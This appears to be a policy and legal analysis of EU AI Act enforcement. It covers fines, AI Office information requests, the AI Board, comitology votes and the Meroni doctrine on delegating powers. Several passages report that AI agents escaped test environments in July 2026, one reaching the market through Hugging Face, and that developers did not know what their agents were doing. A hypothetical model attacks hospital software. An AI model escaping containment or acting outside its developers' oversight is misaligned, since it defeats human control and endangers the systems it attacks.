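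Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that breaches the Act's relevant provisions, fails to answer an information request properly, refuses to carry out a requested measure, or refuses to give access for an evaluation. In each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must take into account any binding commitments and any commitments the provider made in a code of practice.

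The article also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which mount up until a company complies, but it does not give the Commission the power to impose them. This leaves the Commission with less leverage over a rich company that would rather pay a single fine than hand over its model's weights.

The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes with evidence. It can see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings. The provider's own staff see documents with business secrets removed, while named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full versions. Neither group has a right to the internal papers of the Commission, the Board or the scientific panel, so a provider could not use this procedure to read the panel's discussion of an alert.

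The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. An information request, a request for access or even an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period, up to ten years in total. If a breach ended in March 2027 and the Commission sent questions in June 2030, it would have until June 2035. Further questions in 2034 would extend this only to March 2037. The period also pauses while a court considers the Commission's decision.

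### The first requests of 2026

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on what companies chose to share. OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for its Mythos model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesman said that once the Commission's powers began, it would make sure to get any access it needed.

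On 31 July, after agents from both companies had escaped from tests, Commission officials said they would check whether more formal action was necessary.

The AI Office most likely sent its first information requests on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late for at least the first requests, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them. The Commission repeated that figure on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

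The accounts also disagree about who received which questions. Borak links the figure of more than 30 to questions on safety, security and training. Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One, on security, outside testing and monitoring, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal dialogue with the AI Office. Mondaq's version is more plausible, because Virkkunen later said about ten companies received the safety questions. It also fits Mätzler's report that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

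It took longer to establish whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The Commission confirmed that it was in contact with both but would not say whether they were on the list, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, which could have described either company.

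In mid-October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies because the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) repeats this report and describes Virkkunen's public remarks of 9 and 14 October, in which she listed security, outside evaluation and monitoring as the subjects of the requests but didn't name the recipients. These are the same subjects as in August, so the October reports probably concern the first round of questions, though the Office may have sent those questions to the two companies later.

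On Friday 6 November, the AI Office asked the companies about the incidents themselves. It wanted to know how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen announced this in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said the companies had answered the earlier questions and the Office was analysing the replies. They had also filed incident reports, but these didn't give the Commission an overall picture.

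When Mätzler wrote about the requests on 2 December, the Commission had not publicly announced an evaluation, a corrective measure or fine proceedings against either company. It had also not said whether the companies had answered the November questions. Headlines about an EU "investigation" are only loosely accurate, because the formal step is to open fine proceedings under the procedural regulation.

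The first replies may also lead to a dispute about external testing. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, but the detailed commitment to use external experts comes from the code of practice. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports that most leading Western developers have signed the code but Meta has not. Meta could therefore argue that its own tests are enough.

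### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The July incidents happened during tests, which the AI Act largely exempts until a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* shows. Lawyers have argued that the Act therefore doesn't apply to the incidents.

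Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who interpreted the rules differently. The official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The lawyers have the better argument when a model was never on sale. Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially, and a company doesn't supply a model by losing control of it. The definition doesn't mention effects on the market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but that exception was written for planned trials of AI systems and fits an accidental escape badly.

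The Commission's best argument is based on the law's purpose. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the systemic risks that providers must address. If developers are most likely to lose control of a model during tests, exempting tests removes much of the protection. But Parliament and the Council chose to exempt testing, and a court would hesitate to let the Commission narrow that exemption to punish a company.

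The objection is much weaker if the model was already on the market, because running a new test on a released model isn't research "before" its release. This may be why the AI Office asked which models were involved, since the answer could differ between incidents.

The dispute also matters less for information requests than for fines. The Commission may request any information it needs to assess a provider's compliance, and both companies have other models on sale. If a company can't keep an agent inside a test environment, the AI Office has good reason to ask how well the company protects those models too.

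Fining a provider for the July incidents would also be difficult, because the Commission could not yet fine model providers in July and EU law doesn't allow a penalty heavier than the one that applied at the time of the act. The Commission would need a breach that continued into August or began later, such as inadequate security or an incomplete incident report. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

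### Can the AI Office check the answers?

About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all of them joined the safety staff, fewer than 80 people would have to analyse the replies of about ten leading developers, follow new incidents, handle alerts and prepare evaluations. That is probably enough people to read documents critically, but they would struggle to run several deep evaluations at once, and each new model could outdate the results of the last evaluation.

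Appointing outside evaluators is the obvious way to increase capacity, and the procedural regulation makes this fairly easy. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered it access to Mythos. The Commission can require a provider to supply access with a given speed and throughput, so it doesn't need its own data centre to run the largest models. But the evaluators would then be testing the model on the provider's infrastructure, and they would need enough skill to notice if the version they were given differed from the one customers use.

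The AI Office also has weaker powers over models than over systems. Fortune reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. According to Mondaq, the powers to conduct interviews and inspect premises fall under the rules for AI systems. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, include neither power. The AI Office could therefore visit a developer's offices to investigate its chatbot, but would have to investigate the underlying model through documents and technical access.

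The AI Office depends heavily on what providers disclose. The threat of a fine discourages false answers, but it doesn't help when a company doesn't know the truth. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that developers were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Asking the same companies more questions can't fully solve this, so the Office also needs reports from the organisations that agents attack. In serious cases, it should ask for the raw records of what an agent did, because a company's summary can include only what the company noticed.

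## Giving the member states a say

National authorities may know things about an AI incident that the AI Office does not, because a hospital or ministry under attack will normally turn to its own government first. Governments can influence the Commission through the AI Board, whose advice the Commission can reject, and through the Article 98 committee, whose vote can stop an implementing act. For general-purpose models, however, implementing acts contain only general rules, such as how the Commission runs an evaluation. Governments also have less direct influence through their ministers in the Council, who can block a delegated act.

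| Decision | Role of the Board | Political body that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the panel, evaluations and fine proceedings | May advise | Committee of member states |
| Common rules for providers if no code of practice is adequate | May advise | Committee of member states |
| The compute threshold and the designation criteria | May advise | Parliament or the Council |
| Adequacy of a code of practice | Gives an opinion | None |
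| Evaluation of a particular model | Must be consulted | None |
| Designation of a model, corrective measure or fine | No required consultation; notice of some decisions | None |

Governments can therefore vote on how the Commission conducts fine proceedings, but not on whether it fines a particular company.

### How the Board works

Under Article 65, each representative must have enough authority at home to contribute to the Board's work and to collect information from national regulators. The only voting rule the Act sets for the Board is that a two-thirds majority of the representatives (18 of 27) must adopt its rules of procedure. Those rules cover all other voting matters, how the Board selects its chair, and how long the chair serves. The Act doesn't weight votes by population, so Malta's representative has the same formal standing as Germany's.

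Cyprus chaired the Board in March 2026, while it held the Council presidency, which rotates every six months. If the Board's chair always changes with the presidency, nobody will hold the post long enough to build much independent expertise. That would give more influence to the AI Office, which runs the Board's secretariat.

The Board must have two standing subgroups, one for market surveillance authorities and one for the authorities that approve testing bodies for high-risk systems. Neither deals mainly with general-purpose models, but the Board can create other subgroups and invite members of the advisory forum to observe them.

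Most of the tasks in Article 66 concern coordination. The Board shares expertise among countries, helps align national practices and comments on guidelines, standards and draft implementing and delegated acts. The Omnibus added some similar work. The European Union asks the Board in the preamble to recommend common objectives for AI literacy, meaning people's ability to understand and use AI.

### Notice, consultation and "utmost account"

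The amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, uses several different formulas for the Board's involvement:

- **Inform:** before the Commission uses its powers after a qualified alert, and about "any measure" under Articles 91 to 94 (both in Article 90(2)). The Commission must also communicate fines to the Board "as appropriate" (Article 101(4)).
- **Consult:** before an evaluation of a model (Article 92(1)), on the number of experts on the panel (Article 68(2)), and on updates to the specifications of the EU's database of high-risk systems (Article 71(1)).
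- **Take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion:** on codes of practice for models (Article 56(6)) and for labelling AI-generated content (Article 50(7)), and on guidance for monitoring high-risk systems after they go on sale (Article 72(3)).

The Commission must also "involve" the Board when it writes guidelines on the Act, without any rule on what that requires.

Where the Commission only has to inform the Board, it can do so after making its decision. Even where it has to consult the Board, it doesn't have to follow the Board's advice. If the Board opposed an evaluation of Tamarind, the invented model that can break into hospital software, the Commission could go ahead anyway. The Act has no procedure for resolving the disagreement and doesn't require the Commission to explain its decision to the Board.

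"Utmost account" is a stronger phrase, but it doesn't give the Board a veto either. The EU's general law on committees uses the same words for its advisory procedure, in which the Commission makes the final decision. The Commission has to consider the Board's opinion seriously and would be wise to record its reasons for any departure from it.

The Commission's duty to consult the Board may help a provider more than it helps the Board. EU courts can annul a decision if an institution skipped an essential procedural step, and a compulsory consultation usually counts as one. Tamarind's provider could challenge an evaluation by arguing that the Commission never consulted the Board. The Act sets no minimum time for the Board to reply, so the provider might also argue that a message sent the evening before wasn't a real consultation.

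### National opinions on an alert

Article 66 lets governments send the Board their opinions on a qualified alert, and the Board can then give the Commission its own opinion. CMS points out that this overlaps with the work of the AI Office and the scientific panel. The process is more useful if governments supply facts the experts lack, for example that two hospitals have already suffered the kind of attack the alert describes. It would be wasteful for the Board to repeat the experts' technical assessment.

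The timetable makes this difficult, because the AI Office must inform the Board before using its powers, but no rule sets how far in advance. If the Office received a complete alert about Tamarind on 3 May, it could tell the Board on 15 May and send questions to the provider on 17 May, the last day of its two weeks. Governments would have two days to find out what their hospitals knew. They could still comment later, and the Commission would have to consult the Board if it decided to evaluate the model. Sending the Board an early copy of each alert would take the AI Office little effort and give governments most of the two weeks.

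### A vote in the committee

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011), which applies across EU law, sets the committee's rules. A Commission official chairs the committee but doesn't vote. Members normally receive a draft at least 14 days before they meet. Any member can suggest changes, and the chair must look for a version with the widest possible support, so governments can shape a draft without voting it down. In justified cases the chair can ask for written votes. Silence then counts as agreement, but a single member can end the written procedure and force a meeting.

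The AI Act uses the stricter of the two committee procedures, called the examination procedure. It depends on a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. There are three possible results:

- A qualified majority supports the draft. This is a positive opinion, and the Commission must adopt the act.
- A qualified majority opposes it. This is a negative opinion, and the Commission may not adopt the act.
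- Neither side has a qualified majority. The committee has then given no opinion, and the Commission may usually adopt the act.

A blocking minority of either 13 states or at least four states with more than 35% of the population can prevent a positive opinion. Thirteen states are enough because the remaining 14 are too few for a qualified majority. Abstentions don't count towards a qualified majority for either side.

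Suppose the Commission wants to change the 2025 implementing regulation so that the AI Office must give the panel reasons when it closes an alert. Germany has about 19% of the EU's population, France 15%, Italy 13%, Spain 11% and Poland 8%. In each of these invented votes, every state not listed as an opponent votes in favour:

| States against | Population against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France and Italy | About 47% | Positive opinion |
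| The same three and Poland | About 55% | No opinion; the Commission may adopt the change |
| Those four and the ten smallest states | About 61% | No opinion, but 14 states object, so the Commission may not adopt the change yet |
| Those 14 and Spain | More than 70% | Negative opinion |

If only Germany, France and Italy object, the 24 supporters represent about 53% of the population, well below the 65% normally required. The change still passes, because the EU treaty requires at least four states for a blocking minority based on population.

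Poland's opposition gives the opponents a blocking minority, so the committee gives no opinion. The Commission may still adopt the change, even though governments representing most of the EU's population oppose it. The opponents can stop it at this stage only if a simple majority of the states, at least 14, vote against it.

Opposition from 14 states might not be enough to stop the change. The Commission can offer the committee an amended draft within two months, or send the original within one month to an appeal committee, where governments vote again under the same qualified-majority rule. The bar on adopting an act that 14 states oppose applies only in the first committee. If the 14 states repeated their votes on appeal, the result would again be no opinion, but the Commission could then adopt the change. Opponents can be sure of stopping a determined Commission only with a qualified majority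 of their own.

There is an exception for drafts that concern "the protection of the health or safety of humans", which the Commission may not adopt if the first committee gives no opinion. This could matter a great deal for AI. Governments could argue that rules for testing dangerous models qualify, since protecting health and safety is one of the AI Act's stated purposes. The Commission could reply that a rule on who is told why an alert was closed is about procedure, and it would have the better argument. Its argument would be weaker if the rule decided how quickly it could test a model that threatened hospitals. Even where the exception applies, the Commission can still turn to the appeal committee.

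Parliament has no vote on implementing acts, but either Parliament or the Council can warn the Commission that a draft exceeds the powers granted by the underlying law. The Commission must then review the draft, but it may keep it unchanged. According to a summary published by the European Parliament, Parliament had used this right only four times by the end of January 2016, and the Council had never used it. The right would have been a suitable way to challenge the doubtful power to impose interim bans in the 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines. But it covers only drafts, so opponents of that power would now have to go to court.

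### Blocking a delegated act

Parliament and the Council can object to a delegated act only after the Commission has adopted it. Suppose the Commission adopts one that raises the compute threshold to 10²⁶ operations and notifies both institutions on 1 March 2027. They have until 1 June to object, and either can extend the period to 1 September. If both announce early that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner. An objection from either institution stops the act. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, so absent members effectively count in favour of the act. The Council needs a qualified majority. Neither institution can rewrite the act, so if they wanted a higher threshold but not 10²⁶, they would have to block the act and hope the Commission adopts a better one.

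The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts five years from 1 August 2024. It renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends. If either revokes the power earlier, acts already in force stay in force.

A government that dislikes a new threshold therefore has less influence than its vote in the Council suggests. It has to organise a qualified majority against the act within a few months, and if no objection is made in that time, the act takes effect.

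### What governments have done so far

The committee procedure has already shaped the scientific panel. Zenner traced the panel's national quotas to governments' vote on the 2025 implementing regulation. The Commission alone chooses the panel's members. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, which reports the regulation's publication on 10 March 2025, overstates governments' role in appointments. It says that each member state must nominate a candidate and that the Commission and the Board choose among them.

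The committee is also fairly open to outsiders. The Commission must keep a public register of agendas, drafts and voting results. The European Commission (2016) committed to opening important drafts to comment for four weeks before the vote. The AI Act has no similar rule for the Board's agendas, opinions or votes.

The Board's role in codes of practice has become weaker. The 2024 text required the AI Office and the Board to assess together whether a code covered the duties of model providers, and to publish their conclusion. In August 2025, the Commission and the Board both found the code for general-purpose models adequate. The Omnibus gave the assessment to the Commission alone, though it must take utmost account of the Board's opinion. The Board still helps to monitor whether a code achieves its objectives, but the Commission could now declare a code adequate over the Board's objections.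 This loss of influence matters because providers rely on the code to show compliance. If the Commission finds a code inadequate and wants to replace it with common rules, it needs an implementing act, on which governments vote.

The Board's meeting on 20 March 2026 was mostly about policy and coordination. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026) describes discussions of the Commission's AI strategy, the Omnibus negotiations and national schemes for testing new AI systems under supervision. Members also saw a second draft of the code on labelling AI-generated content, which included suggestions governments had sent through the Board. They endorsed three subgroup reports. The Commission couldn't yet use its enforcement powers over models, so there were no cases to discuss.

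By the Board's next publicly reported meeting, on 17 September, the AI Office had sent its first requests for information. The draft agenda, which Politico saw and the Greek news site Reporter.gr describes, included updates on EU and international AI policy and a "technical briefing" on recent AI incidents. According to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist, the Board would also consider work on AI in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The meeting followed calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development, so governments had political as well as legal reasons to want information.

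A briefing is useful, but it isn't a request for the Board's opinion. This one came about two months after the July incidents and three weeks after the first requests to providers. The Commission may have told governments about those requests earlier in private. If it didn't, it could argue that it had no duty to, because the sentence on informing the Board is in the article on alerts and no alert is publicly known. Governments could settle this by asking the Commission to promise notice of every formal measure, with or without a prior alert.

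### Should governments vote on each case?

The argument for more national influence is strongest when the Commission wants to take a model off the market. Companies, hospitals and public offices in all 27 countries might depend on it, and their governments would have to deal with the disruption. Yet the Act gives national authorities clearer rights over a single AI system than over the model it is built on. Article 75 requires the AI Office to notify the authority responsible for each affected market before it withdraws or restricts a system under its exclusive supervision. Article 93, which covers withdrawing a model, has no such rule, although withdrawing a model could affect thousands of systems.

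A vote on each case would give governments real power, but it would also slow the Commission down. The committee normally needs 14 days' notice. If the Commission then had to appeal, it could take up to a month to refer the case, and the appeal committee could take two more months to reply. An AI model that was helping people attack hospitals could stay on sale for more than three months. EU law has an urgent procedure, in which the Commission acts first and asks the committee within 14 days. Parliament and the Council could adopt a similar procedure for AI models, so delay alone isn't a reason to reject a vote.

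The more serious objection is that politics could influence the votes. The French government would come under pressure to protect Mistral, a French company, from a fine or a costly designation. Other governments might trade their votes for support on an unrelated matter. A fine should depend on evidence of a breach, and the provider has a right to answer that evidence before the people who decide. Ministers' representatives voting on their governments' instructions would not have heard the provider, and a court would struggle to review their reasons.

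Experience with genetically modified food suggests that case-by-case votes may not give governments much control. Member states vote on individual authorisations and have repeatedly failed to reach a qualified majority for or against, which leaves the Commission to decide alone. Governments can then blame the Commission for a decision they had the chance to stop. In 2017 the Commission proposed changes to the appeal committee to deal with deadlocks in sensitive areas, but according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, the proposal stalled in negotiations.

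Requiring the Commission to consult the member states before its most serious decisions would be better than giving them a vote. Under EU competition law, the Commission must already consult a committee of national competition authorities before it fines a cartel, and it must take the utmost account of their opinion. Governments can raise facts and objections, but the Commission remains responsible for the decision and has to defend it in court.

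For models, consulting the Board need not cause any delay. The Commission must normally give a provider at least ten working days to respond before it requests a withdrawal, and the Board could give its opinion in the same period. In an emergency, the Commission could act first and consult the Board immediately afterwards. Designations and fines leave even more time, because hearing the provider already takes weeks. The Commission could do this without a change in the law, since the Board can already give opinions on any matter related to the Act.

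## Testing whether a power may lawfully be delegated

Parliament and the Council could amend the AI Act to give the Board, the panel or a new agency more power over general-purpose models, but the EU's treaties limit how much. The treaties give powers to named institutions, including the Commission. Because they have few rules on the agencies the EU has created since, the Court of Justice applies the Meroni doctrine, which limits how much discretion an institution or the legislature can give to other bodies.

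### A levy on scrap metal

The doctrine comes from Case 9/56, which the Court decided in June 1958. The High Authority, the forerunner of today's Commission, ran the European Coal and Steel Community. Imported scrap metal cost more than European scrap, so the High Authority made steelmakers pay into a fund that evened out the price. It delegated management of the fund to the "Brussels Agencies", which Kozina, Martinić and Mihalić (2017) describe as bodies founded under Belgian private law.

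Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment and argued that the High Authority had no right to delegate its powers. Meroni won, but the Court held that an institution can entrust tasks even to private bodies if it does so by an express decision.

Whether the delegation was lawful depended mainly on what kind of power the institution gave away. In the passage Patrin (2021) reproduces, the Court allowed institutions to delegate "clearly defined executive powers", because a court can check their use strictly against objective criteria. It did not allow them to delegate "a wide margin of discretion" that could amount to making economic policy. For example, an agency that multiplies a company's tonnes of scrap by a fixed rate is only carrying out a policy. If the agency also chooses the rate, it decides how much some steelmakers subsidise others, and its choices replace those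 of the institution.

The Court's reason was institutional balance. The treaty divided power among particular institutions, and the Court treated that division as a guarantee for the companies subject to the treaty. Delegating wide discretion would make the guarantee ineffective.

The High Authority had kept the right to refuse approval of the agencies' decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union recalled in 2024 that this was not enough, because a veto alone did not leave the High Authority responsible for the policy. According to *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014), the Court also had no jurisdiction over the agencies' own actions.

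### How later judgments changed the rule

In **Romano** (98/80, 1981), a pensioner disputed the exchange rate that a Belgian insurance institute used for his Italian pension. The institute had relied on a decision by a commission of national officials responsible for migrant workers' social security. The Court held that such a body could not adopt "acts having the force of law". For decades, lawyers took this to mean that EU agencies could not make general binding rules.

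**Short selling (C-270/12, 2014).** A short seller sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. An EU law let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, restrict or ban short selling if there was a threat to financial markets or stability with effects across borders and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. The United Kingdom argued that the law broke both earlier rulings, as European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014) explains.

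The Court disagreed. *Eroding Meroni* (Simoncini, 2025) describes how the Court accepted that ESMA could have some discretion because the law set conditions, courts could review ESMA's decisions and the work required professional expertise. The Court also found that Romano didn't prevent ESMA from adopting general measures, since the treaties now expressly recognise that agencies can adopt them.

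**Banco Popular (C-551/22 P, 2024).** On 6 June 2017 the European Central Bank declared Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, failing or likely to fail. The next day the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, adopted a plan to sell the bank to Banco Santander for one euro. The Commission endorsed the plan in less than an hour. Two foundations then sued the SRB.

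The Court of Justice held that the claimants had sued the wrong body, because the SRB's plan had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it. The Commission could object to the plan's discretionary parts within 24 hours, and on some points the Council had the final say. The SRB then had eight hours to change the plan in line with the reasons they gave. Unlike the High Authority in 1958, the Commission and the Council could therefore substitute their own judgment for the SRB's.

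The Court also refused to separate the SRB's technical assessments from its policy choices when it decided whom the foundations could sue, calling the two "inextricably linked". Technical assessments and policy choices about AI are often linked in the same way. How often a model succeeds in hacking a hospital is a technical question, but a decision to withdraw the model also depends on how much risk and disruption society should accept.

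In **ABLV** (C-602/22 P, 2025), the SRB had decided that the public interest did not require it to rescue or restructure a failing Latvian bank. The bank argued that an agency could not make that decision alone, and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) explains that, to refuse action, the SRB only had to find that the legal conditions weren't met, without choosing among rescue tools, and that the refusal imposed no measures and committed no money. The SRB could therefore take the decision without the Commission's endorsement.

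### Five questions

The cases suggest an order in which to test a proposed power:

1. Is the body outside the institution that holds the power? If not, the Meroni doctrine doesn't apply.
2. Does the body's act bind anyone? Advice and drafts normally pass, because another body makes the decision.
3. How much discretion does the body have? Checking whether facts meet a condition involves much less than reconciling conflicting policy aims.
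4. Has the legislature set criteria that are precise enough for a court to apply?
5. Can the Commission or the Council replace the body's judgment with its own, and must it then answer for the result?

The more discretion a body has, the stricter the criteria must be. Where discretion is widest, an EU institution must make the final decision.

The distinction between advice and binding acts is not clear-cut. Simoncini notes that EU agencies issue guidelines that companies and national regulators find hard to ignore, because the law may require them to justify any departure and the agency may publish the names of those who don't comply. In a 2021 case, the Court of Justice agreed to review banking guidelines when a national court asked about them, although nobody could have sued to annul them directly.

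### Why the AI Office avoids the problem

The AI Office does not meet the first condition for a Meroni problem, because it is part of the Commission. When the Office evaluates a model, the Commission is exercising a power that Parliament and the Council gave it. Article 93 also lets the Commission request a model's withdrawal where "necessary and appropriate". Such wide discretion would be much harder to justify if it were given to an independent agency.

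A different rule limits delegation inside the Commission. The 27 commissioners are collectively responsible for its decisions, so they can let one commissioner or an official take routine measures but must decide the most important matters together. In competition cases, the EU courts have allowed a single commissioner to order an inspection but required the full Commission to adopt a decision finding a cartel. By analogy, AI Office staff could probably handle many information requests in the Commission's name, while the commissioners should decide together whether to impose a large fine.

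The drawback is that the Office is less independent. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that the management plan of the Commission's digital department determines the Office's priorities and resources. The Commission decision that set up the Office also tasks it with supporting the rapid development and use of trustworthy AI, partly for the sake of EU competitiveness. The same staff may therefore have to investigate European developers and also help them grow. The Commission's confidentiality rules can make it hard for outsiders to tell which aim influenced a decision.

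The legislature could reduce this drawback without creating an agency. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, belongs to the Commission, but its director-general may not take instructions from anyone on investigations. Parliament and the Council could give the head of the AI Office similar protection and let the Office publish its recommendation in each case. The commissioners could still reject the recommendation, but they would have to do so openly.

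### What the panel could decide

The scientific panel's status is less obvious. The Commission appoints the panel's members and provides its staff but cannot instruct the members, so it is safer to treat the panel as an outside body.

The scientific panel's alerts pass the Meroni test even though the standard for sending one, "reason to suspect", is vague. This is because an alert doesn't change the provider's duties, and the AI Office decides whether to act on it.

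Making alerts binding would be legally risky. If 31 experts could give Tamarind systemic-risk status by voting for an alert, they would be applying the unweighted criteria in Annex XIII, and no institution could correct their judgment. A Commission veto might not be enough, since the Court rejected a bare veto in 1958. The Commission would need the power to reach its own conclusion on the evidence, which is close to what it has now.

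The legislature has more freedom to strengthen the procedure for handling alerts. It could require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert, or to reply to the panel's specific findings, without giving the panel a decision that belongs to the Commission.

### An independent agency with power to designate, recall and fine

If the EU created an AI agency with its own legal personality and made its decisions binding, each power given to it would have to be tested separately for lawfulness. No court has ruled on such an agency, so the last column is a prediction based on the cases.

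| Power | Discretion | Could the agency decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a model passed the compute threshold | Very little | Yes |
| Decide not to designate a model | Limited by the criteria | Probably |
| Designate a model below the threshold | Considerable | Probably, with tighter criteria |
| Restrict a model temporarily in an emergency | Considerable | Probably, under strict conditions |
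| Recall a model permanently | Wide | Probably not |
| Fine a provider | Depends on the rules for setting fines | Probably, with fixed ranges |
| Change the compute threshold | Wide | No |

Confirming that training took more than 10²⁵ operations is mostly arithmetic, but designating a smaller model requires more discretion. The short-selling judgment supports delegating this power to the agency, since the Court accepted discretion that called for technical expertise. The legislature could make the delegation easier to defend legally by setting minimum test results or defining what counts as an "equivalent" impact.

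The agency has a stronger position under the ABLV judgment when it decides not to designate a model. It would only have to find that the model didn't meet the conditions, and the decision would impose no measures on anyone. The comparison is imperfect because the SRB applied more closely defined conditions than those in Annex XIII.

A permanent recall of Tamarind could protect hospitals from attack but also shut down thousands of products built on the model. Deciding on a recall means weighing safety against that disruption, much as in a bank rescue, and the words "necessary and appropriate" give a court little to check. The agency would therefore need the Commission's endorsement.

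Endorsement does not have to take long. Under the timetable for banks, if the agency proposed a recall at noon on Monday, the Commission would have until noon on Tuesday to object. If it objected at that deadline because it wanted only to block Tamarind's access to hacking tools, the agency would have until eight that evening to rewrite the measure.

A temporary ban is closer to the short-selling case. The law could restrict such bans to cases where tests have shown a specific serious danger, the provider has failed to fix it and national authorities cannot contain it. It could also make the ban expire after a few weeks unless the agency renews it.

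ESMA already fines credit rating agencies under a law that sets a range for each type of breach and lists factors that raise or lower the amount. The AI Act mainly sets maximum fines. An independent AI agency would need a much more detailed scale, although the Court of Justice's power to change a fine would help control the agency's discretion.

Changing the 10²⁵ threshold would amend the Act itself, and the treaties allow Parliament and the Council to delegate that power only to the Commission. The agency could, however, write the proposal. EU financial agencies already draft detailed technical rules for the Commission to adopt, and the procedure limits the Commission's freedom to change their drafts.

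### Proposals for reform

In its 2023 negotiating position on the Act, the European Parliament proposed an independent AI Office, set up as a separate EU body with legal personality. Its tasks were largely advice and coordination, so Meroni would hardly have been an obstacle. But the Office would have had much less power over providers than the Commission has today.

Novelli and colleagues go further and suggest turning the AI Office into a decentralised agency that could issue binding decisions, subject to appeal and court review. They argue that this would protect the agency from the Commission's political priorities, but acknowledge that it could become isolated, pursue aims that conflict with EU policy or define its remit narrowly to limit its workload.

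The agencies proposed as models don't fully support the plan. The European Food Safety Authority gives scientific advice, and the European Medicines Agency recommends whether to authorise a medicine, but the Commission normally makes the binding decision. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the Single Resolution Board (SRB) are better precedents. They show that an agency needs either detailed criteria or an institution that can overrule it. Court review alone wouldn't be enough for a permanent recall.

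Novelli and colleagues propose that the Commission keep staff whose expertise overlaps with the agency's, to prevent the agency from drifting away from EU policy. This would also help the delegation satisfy Meroni, because the Commission could not seriously reconsider a recall within a day if all its AI experts had moved to the agency. However, duplicating scarce experts would be expensive, and the two teams would compete for the same recruits.

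The proposal to merge the scientific panel with the advisory forum raises fewer questions about delegation. It is meant to streamline the advisory bodies and combine technical and social advice. Since neither body makes binding decisions, Meroni doesn't prevent a merger. But the forum's industry members could then take part in alerts about their employers or competitors, which would undermine the independence that Article 68 requires. The fallback proposal, a joint annual report, would avoid this problem. Subgroups within a merged body might also work if only the independent experts could vote on alerts.

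Another proposal would let the AI Board correct national authorities that apply the Act inconsistently. The European Data Protection Board has a similar power to settle disputes between privacy regulators. The new power should pass the test if the AI Board could rule only on whether an authority had applied the law correctly. A power to set enforcement priorities for all 27 countries would be much more doubtful.

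Their last structural proposal is a coordination hub where EU bodies dealing with AI would make decisions together. It would be lawful as a forum for sharing information and agreeing on joint work. If the hub made binding decisions, the law would have to specify which body was responsible for them, or a company might not know which body to take to court.

The most practical design would split the powers between an agency and the Commission. The agency could investigate, classify models under detailed criteria and impose fines within fixed ranges, while the Commission would endorse permanent recalls. This would give experts more independence than they have now without requiring the Court to abandon its case law. But the Commission would keep the final say on permanent recalls, the decision most exposed to political and commercial pressure, so the design would only partly achieve what supporters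 of an agency want.

### Does Meroni still bind?

Simoncini argues that the doctrine has eroded in practice and in the Court's judgments. Agencies shape EU rules through drafts and guidelines even where they can't adopt binding acts, and the short-selling case let an agency exercise discretion openly. She thinks the distinction between technical and political decisions should be dropped, because complex technical assessments can involve value judgments. In her view, agencies should be able to use discretion once the legislature has settled the priorities and policy choices.

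That approach suits AI well. An evaluator testing Tamarind must choose which attacks to try and how much help to give the model, and these choices affect the result. So agencies could not follow a rule that limited them to neutral technical findings. A more realistic rule would have the legislature decide what level of danger justifies action and let experts judge whether a model reaches it.

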